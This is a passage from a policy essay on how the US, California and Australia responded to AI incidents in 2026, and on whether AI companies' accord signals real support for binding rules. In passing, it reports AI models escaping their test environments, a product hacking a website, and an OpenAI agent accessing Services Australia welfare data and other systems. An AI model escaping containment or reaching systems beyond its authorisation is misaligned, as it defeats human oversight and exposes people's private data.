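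The task force's first case concerned Anthropic's visa applications. The task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. Clayton said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This language is much firmer than Trump's had been. But federal agencies' October guidance on preparing for and handling incidents is voluntary, and Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

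The task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing the reporting process. He had helped get Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and a company might hesitate to volunteer damaging information to an official who had recently helped punish a developer. A law requiring companies to report would partly solve this if it also limited how officials could use the reports.

The Justice Department set up its own task force after the midterms. It concentrates on foreign actors and fraudsters who misuse or compromise American AI (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*), but neither group was responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

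### California and Australia go further

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, but on 18 November 2026 he published expert recommendations that are in some ways stronger. Under the recommendations, the state would set safety standards, require independent tests throughout training and deployment, order dangerous models to shut down in an emergency, and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had also recently signed SB 813, the bill on private organisations that verify AI systems.

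Newsom's change of position is probably the clearest case of the incidents influencing an American official, since he ordered the review in September and cited AI models escaping their test environments. But legislators have yet to pass the proposals and Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will face the companies' objections when a bill reaches the governor.

In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data held by Services Australia, which administers welfare payments, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until mid-September. The government ordered an urgent review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor but promised a new AI safety regulator. Several recommendations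 only commit ministers to "consider" measures such as mandatory incident reports or a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Still, Australia, which has no frontier developer of its own to protect, has moved towards binding rules faster than Washington.

### A split, or a way of avoiding rules?

The case that the coalition has split depends on the president's refusal when the heads of the two leading developers asked for limits that would bind their own companies. If AI firms had captured the White House, their requests should have carried more weight. Trump said he refused because the United States must win the race, a view he held before the incidents and didn't need lobbyists to persuade him of.

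Some firms moved away from the president's position while others stayed close to it, but the industry and the president didn't break with each other. Amodei signed the voluntary accord 17 days after publishing his essay. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, had given millions to the super PAC that campaigns against stronger state laws. The companies also disagreed among themselves. Zuckerberg opposed a joint slowdown and described the accord as a starting point for industry standards.

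Critics who think the accord is a way of avoiding binding rules can point to companies' earlier conduct. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar complaint when dozens of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published a letter asking governments to fund defences against AI cyberattacks. Its JB Branch said the industry had fought "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and now wanted help with dangers it had created, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. He argued that a threat serious enough for urgent public action is serious enough for binding rules and independent oversight. That is hard to dispute, but his complaint treats the industry as one actor, and Anthropic had supported California's disclosure law and opposed the federal ban on state AI laws.

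The companies' statements are weak evidence of whether they want strict rules or only want to avoid regulation. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would usually have little reason to publish an outline of a law with speed limits. But if it expected the president to veto any such law, it might call for one to improve its reputation, with little risk of being bound by it. How the companies act when a strict bill has a real chance of passing will be much better evidence.

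In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators would still have to join them, along with up to 40 Republican representatives, based on his count of at least 250 House Democrats. He sees signs that whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and emergency shutdown mechanisms might attract majorities that large. He also suggests adding these measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway, which are harder for a president to veto.

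The two readings predict different behaviour in 2027.

| In 2027 | If the coalition has split | If the accord is a way to avoid rules |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors start work | Some publish criticism, and companies delay models because of it | Companies announce that they have auditors but publish little of what they find |
| The task force reports in February | Leading developers press for a legal duty to report incidents | Companies and officials call voluntary reporting sufficient |
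| Congress debates a frontier law | OpenAI and Anthropic support enforceable limits even if states may go further | Companies support a law only if it is mild and overrides the states |
| Trump threatens a veto | Companies lobby Republicans to override it | Companies express regret and do nothing |
| California considers shutdown powers | Leading developers accept them or negotiate over details | Trade groups fight them while executives keep praising regulation |

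A company could welcome a federal law that merely copied the accord either as a first step towards limits or as a replacement for stricter state laws, so its support wouldn't show whether it wants limits. Political donations may reveal more. If OpenAI's leaders want the rules they have asked for, they should stop funding campaigns against legislators who propose them.
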